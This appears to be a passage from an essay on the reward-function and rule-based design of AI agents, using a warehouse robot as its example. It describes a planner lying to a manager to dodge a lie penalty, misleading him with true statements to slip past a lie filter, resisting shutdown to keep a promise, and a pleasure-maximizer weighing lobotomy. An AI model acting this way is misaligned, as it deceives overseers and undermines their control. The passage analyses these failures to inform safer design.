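Engineers do something like consequentializing when they turn a moral rule into a term in a reward function. For example, "Don't lie" becomes a penalty for lying, and the agent still maximizes its return. The result can be very different from the original rule.

Suppose the warehouse robot loses 10 points for every lie it tells, with a discount of 0.9. It also answers customers through a screen that runs a fixed script, and the designers count the screen's lies as the robot's own. In three steps, five customers will ask about lost parcels, and the script will tell each one that the parcel is on its way. The planner can't edit the script. It can tell the shift manager that the screen is faulty, which is false, and the manager will then turn it off. (He does this only for faults, so an honest request would fail.)

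| Choice now | The robot's lies | Effect on the return |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the manager the screen is faulty | 1, now | −10 |
| Say nothing | 5, three steps later | −5 × 10 × 0.9³ = −36.45 |

The lie loses 10 points but avoids a loss of 36.45, so the planner lies. A heavier penalty doesn't help. If the penalty were 1,000 points per lie, lying would score −1,000 and telling the truth −3,645, so the robot would gain a hundred times as much by lying. With this penalty, honesty is an outcome that the agent promotes, so it will tell one lie to avoid five.

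The fixed script matters to the example because a planner that controlled the later answers, and gained nothing by lying, could plan to tell the truth each time. The conflict arises when an agent expects to do wrong later and can't prevent it by deciding now not to. People who know their own weaknesses are sometimes in this position.

The ranking that made Abe keep his promise doesn't solve this problem. The robot is already penalized only for its own lies, so it has no reason to lie to prevent a colleague's. To stop it from telling one lie now to avoid telling more later, the designers would also have to make the ranking depend on time, so that at every step only a lie told at that step counts. The robot would then refuse to deceive the manager, but its plans could become unreliable. Suppose a route earns 8 points if the robot tells a lie at the end of it, three steps from now. At the start,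 that future lie carries no penalty, so the robot values the route at 0.9³ × 8, or about 5.8. On arrival, the lie would earn 8 points but incur a penalty of 10, so the robot refuses and has wasted the trip. It could avoid this only by predicting its own refusals.

It doesn't work to put honesty strictly first either, by having the robot minimize the expected number of lies and consider deliveries only to break ties. This robot would still tell one lie to prevent five, and it would give up any number of deliveries to make a lie very slightly less likely. Hammond's continuity condition also excludes rankings that put one goal strictly first, and no utility function can represent them.

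The simplest solution is to remove lying from the actions the robot can take. A filter checks each statement before the robot makes it and blocks the false ones. The robot then stays silent and receives a penalty of 36.45 points for the five lies, because no action it is allowed to take would prevent them. Honesty is now a constraint on the robot's actions, as in Carlsmith's proposal.

MuZero already removes illegal moves at the root of its search tree, so such a filter could go there. It would keep the robot from telling a lie now, even if some of its plans include later lies. In Dreamer, the filter could check the actor's output. This would work whether or not the actor forecast anything, so the constraint doesn't depend on whether the agent is a consequentialist in the alignment sense.

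A filter blocks only what its test counts as a lie. The robot could truthfully tell the manager that the screen flickered this morning and let him draw the wrong conclusion. If the filter allows this, the nearest unblocked neighbor problem arises again. A capable planner will find this way of misleading the manager, because it now carries no penalty and avoids a loss of 36.45 points.

### Whether a rule-following AI would be safer

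*Deontological* moral theories hold that some acts are wrong even when they would lead to better results. The philosopher William D'Alessandro argues that an AI governed by standard versions of deontology need not be especially safe, even though deontology might seem the natural remedy for an AI that will do anything to reach its goal. He holds that an AI can be moral or safe without being both, and he would put safety first where the two conflict.

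The history of ethics gives his caution some support. In Ross's theory, one duty can outweigh another, and even the duty not to punish the innocent can be outweighed. An AI with duties like these would keep its promises in ordinary life, but in an emergency, or what it mistook for one, it might set aside its duty not to harm people. Moderate rules like these are overridden when the stakes are high, which is also when powerful AI is most dangerous.

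Absolute rules allow no exceptions, but people can redescribe an act so that the rule no longer applies. Thomas Aquinas taught that theft is always unjust. He also held that someone in desperate need who takes what another person can spare isn't guilty of theft, because in an emergency the surplus becomes common property. This may be a sensible view of property, but an AI that reasoned the same way about "deception" or "harm" could follow every rule as it understood it and still do what its designers meant to forbid.

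Uncertainty creates another difficulty, because every trip across the warehouse carries some risk of hurting someone. A ban on any risk of injury would stop the robot from moving. If the designers allow risks of up to one in a million per trip, a million trips at that limit have about a 63 percent chance of causing at least one injury. To limit the total risk, the robot or its designers have to add up risks over time, which means weighing consequences again.

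Some duties could work against human control. Suppose the robot has promised to deliver a customer's parcel by noon, and an engineer tries to shut it down at eleven. A duty to keep promises would give it a reason to resist.

One reply is that developers don't have to give an AI a whole moral theory. The designers of an AI like the one Carlsmith wants can choose the acts it refuses on safety grounds. The rule "Never interfere with the stop button" is a poor summary of ethics, but it resolves the case of the promised parcel if it takes priority over the robot's promises. Redescription and risk are still problems for such a rule. D'Alessandro's argument is therefore much stronger against relying on a standard moral theory for safety than against constraints that designers write specifically for safety.

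### What the shared word confuses

Alignment writers warn about consequentialist AI with goals that leave people out. This is almost the opposite of the most direct misreading, that an AI will care about everyone's welfare, as a utilitarian does, once it becomes consequentialist.

Claims about how agents choose also do not establish how people ought to live. According to the forum post, circular preferences can cost an agent money, but this "in no way implies" that anyone should be a consequentialist in ethics. A consistent set of preferences can still be immoral. If planning AI proves dangerous, that is evidence about what people can safely build, but it is not evidence against consequentialism as an account of what makes acts right.

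A friend of the post's author claimed that everybody is a consequentialist whether they realize it or not, since people often defend their rules by saying they work out better in the long run. Some people may justify their rules this way, but that doesn't show that they compare outcomes whenever they act. Someone who keeps a promise because they gave their word may not have such a justification at all.

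The two senses of consequentialism overlap if someone builds a planner whose objective comes from a consequentialist moral theory. Objections to the theory then become predictions about how the planner would behave. One old objection to Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, which counts only pleasure and pain, is that it would require lobotomizing people if losing their intellectual discontents would let them enjoy simple pleasures more. Bentham's followers can answer that a sensible person would never decide by such a calculation, but a planner rewarded for total pleasure would. If its model included brain surgery, it would evaluate lobotomy along with its other options.
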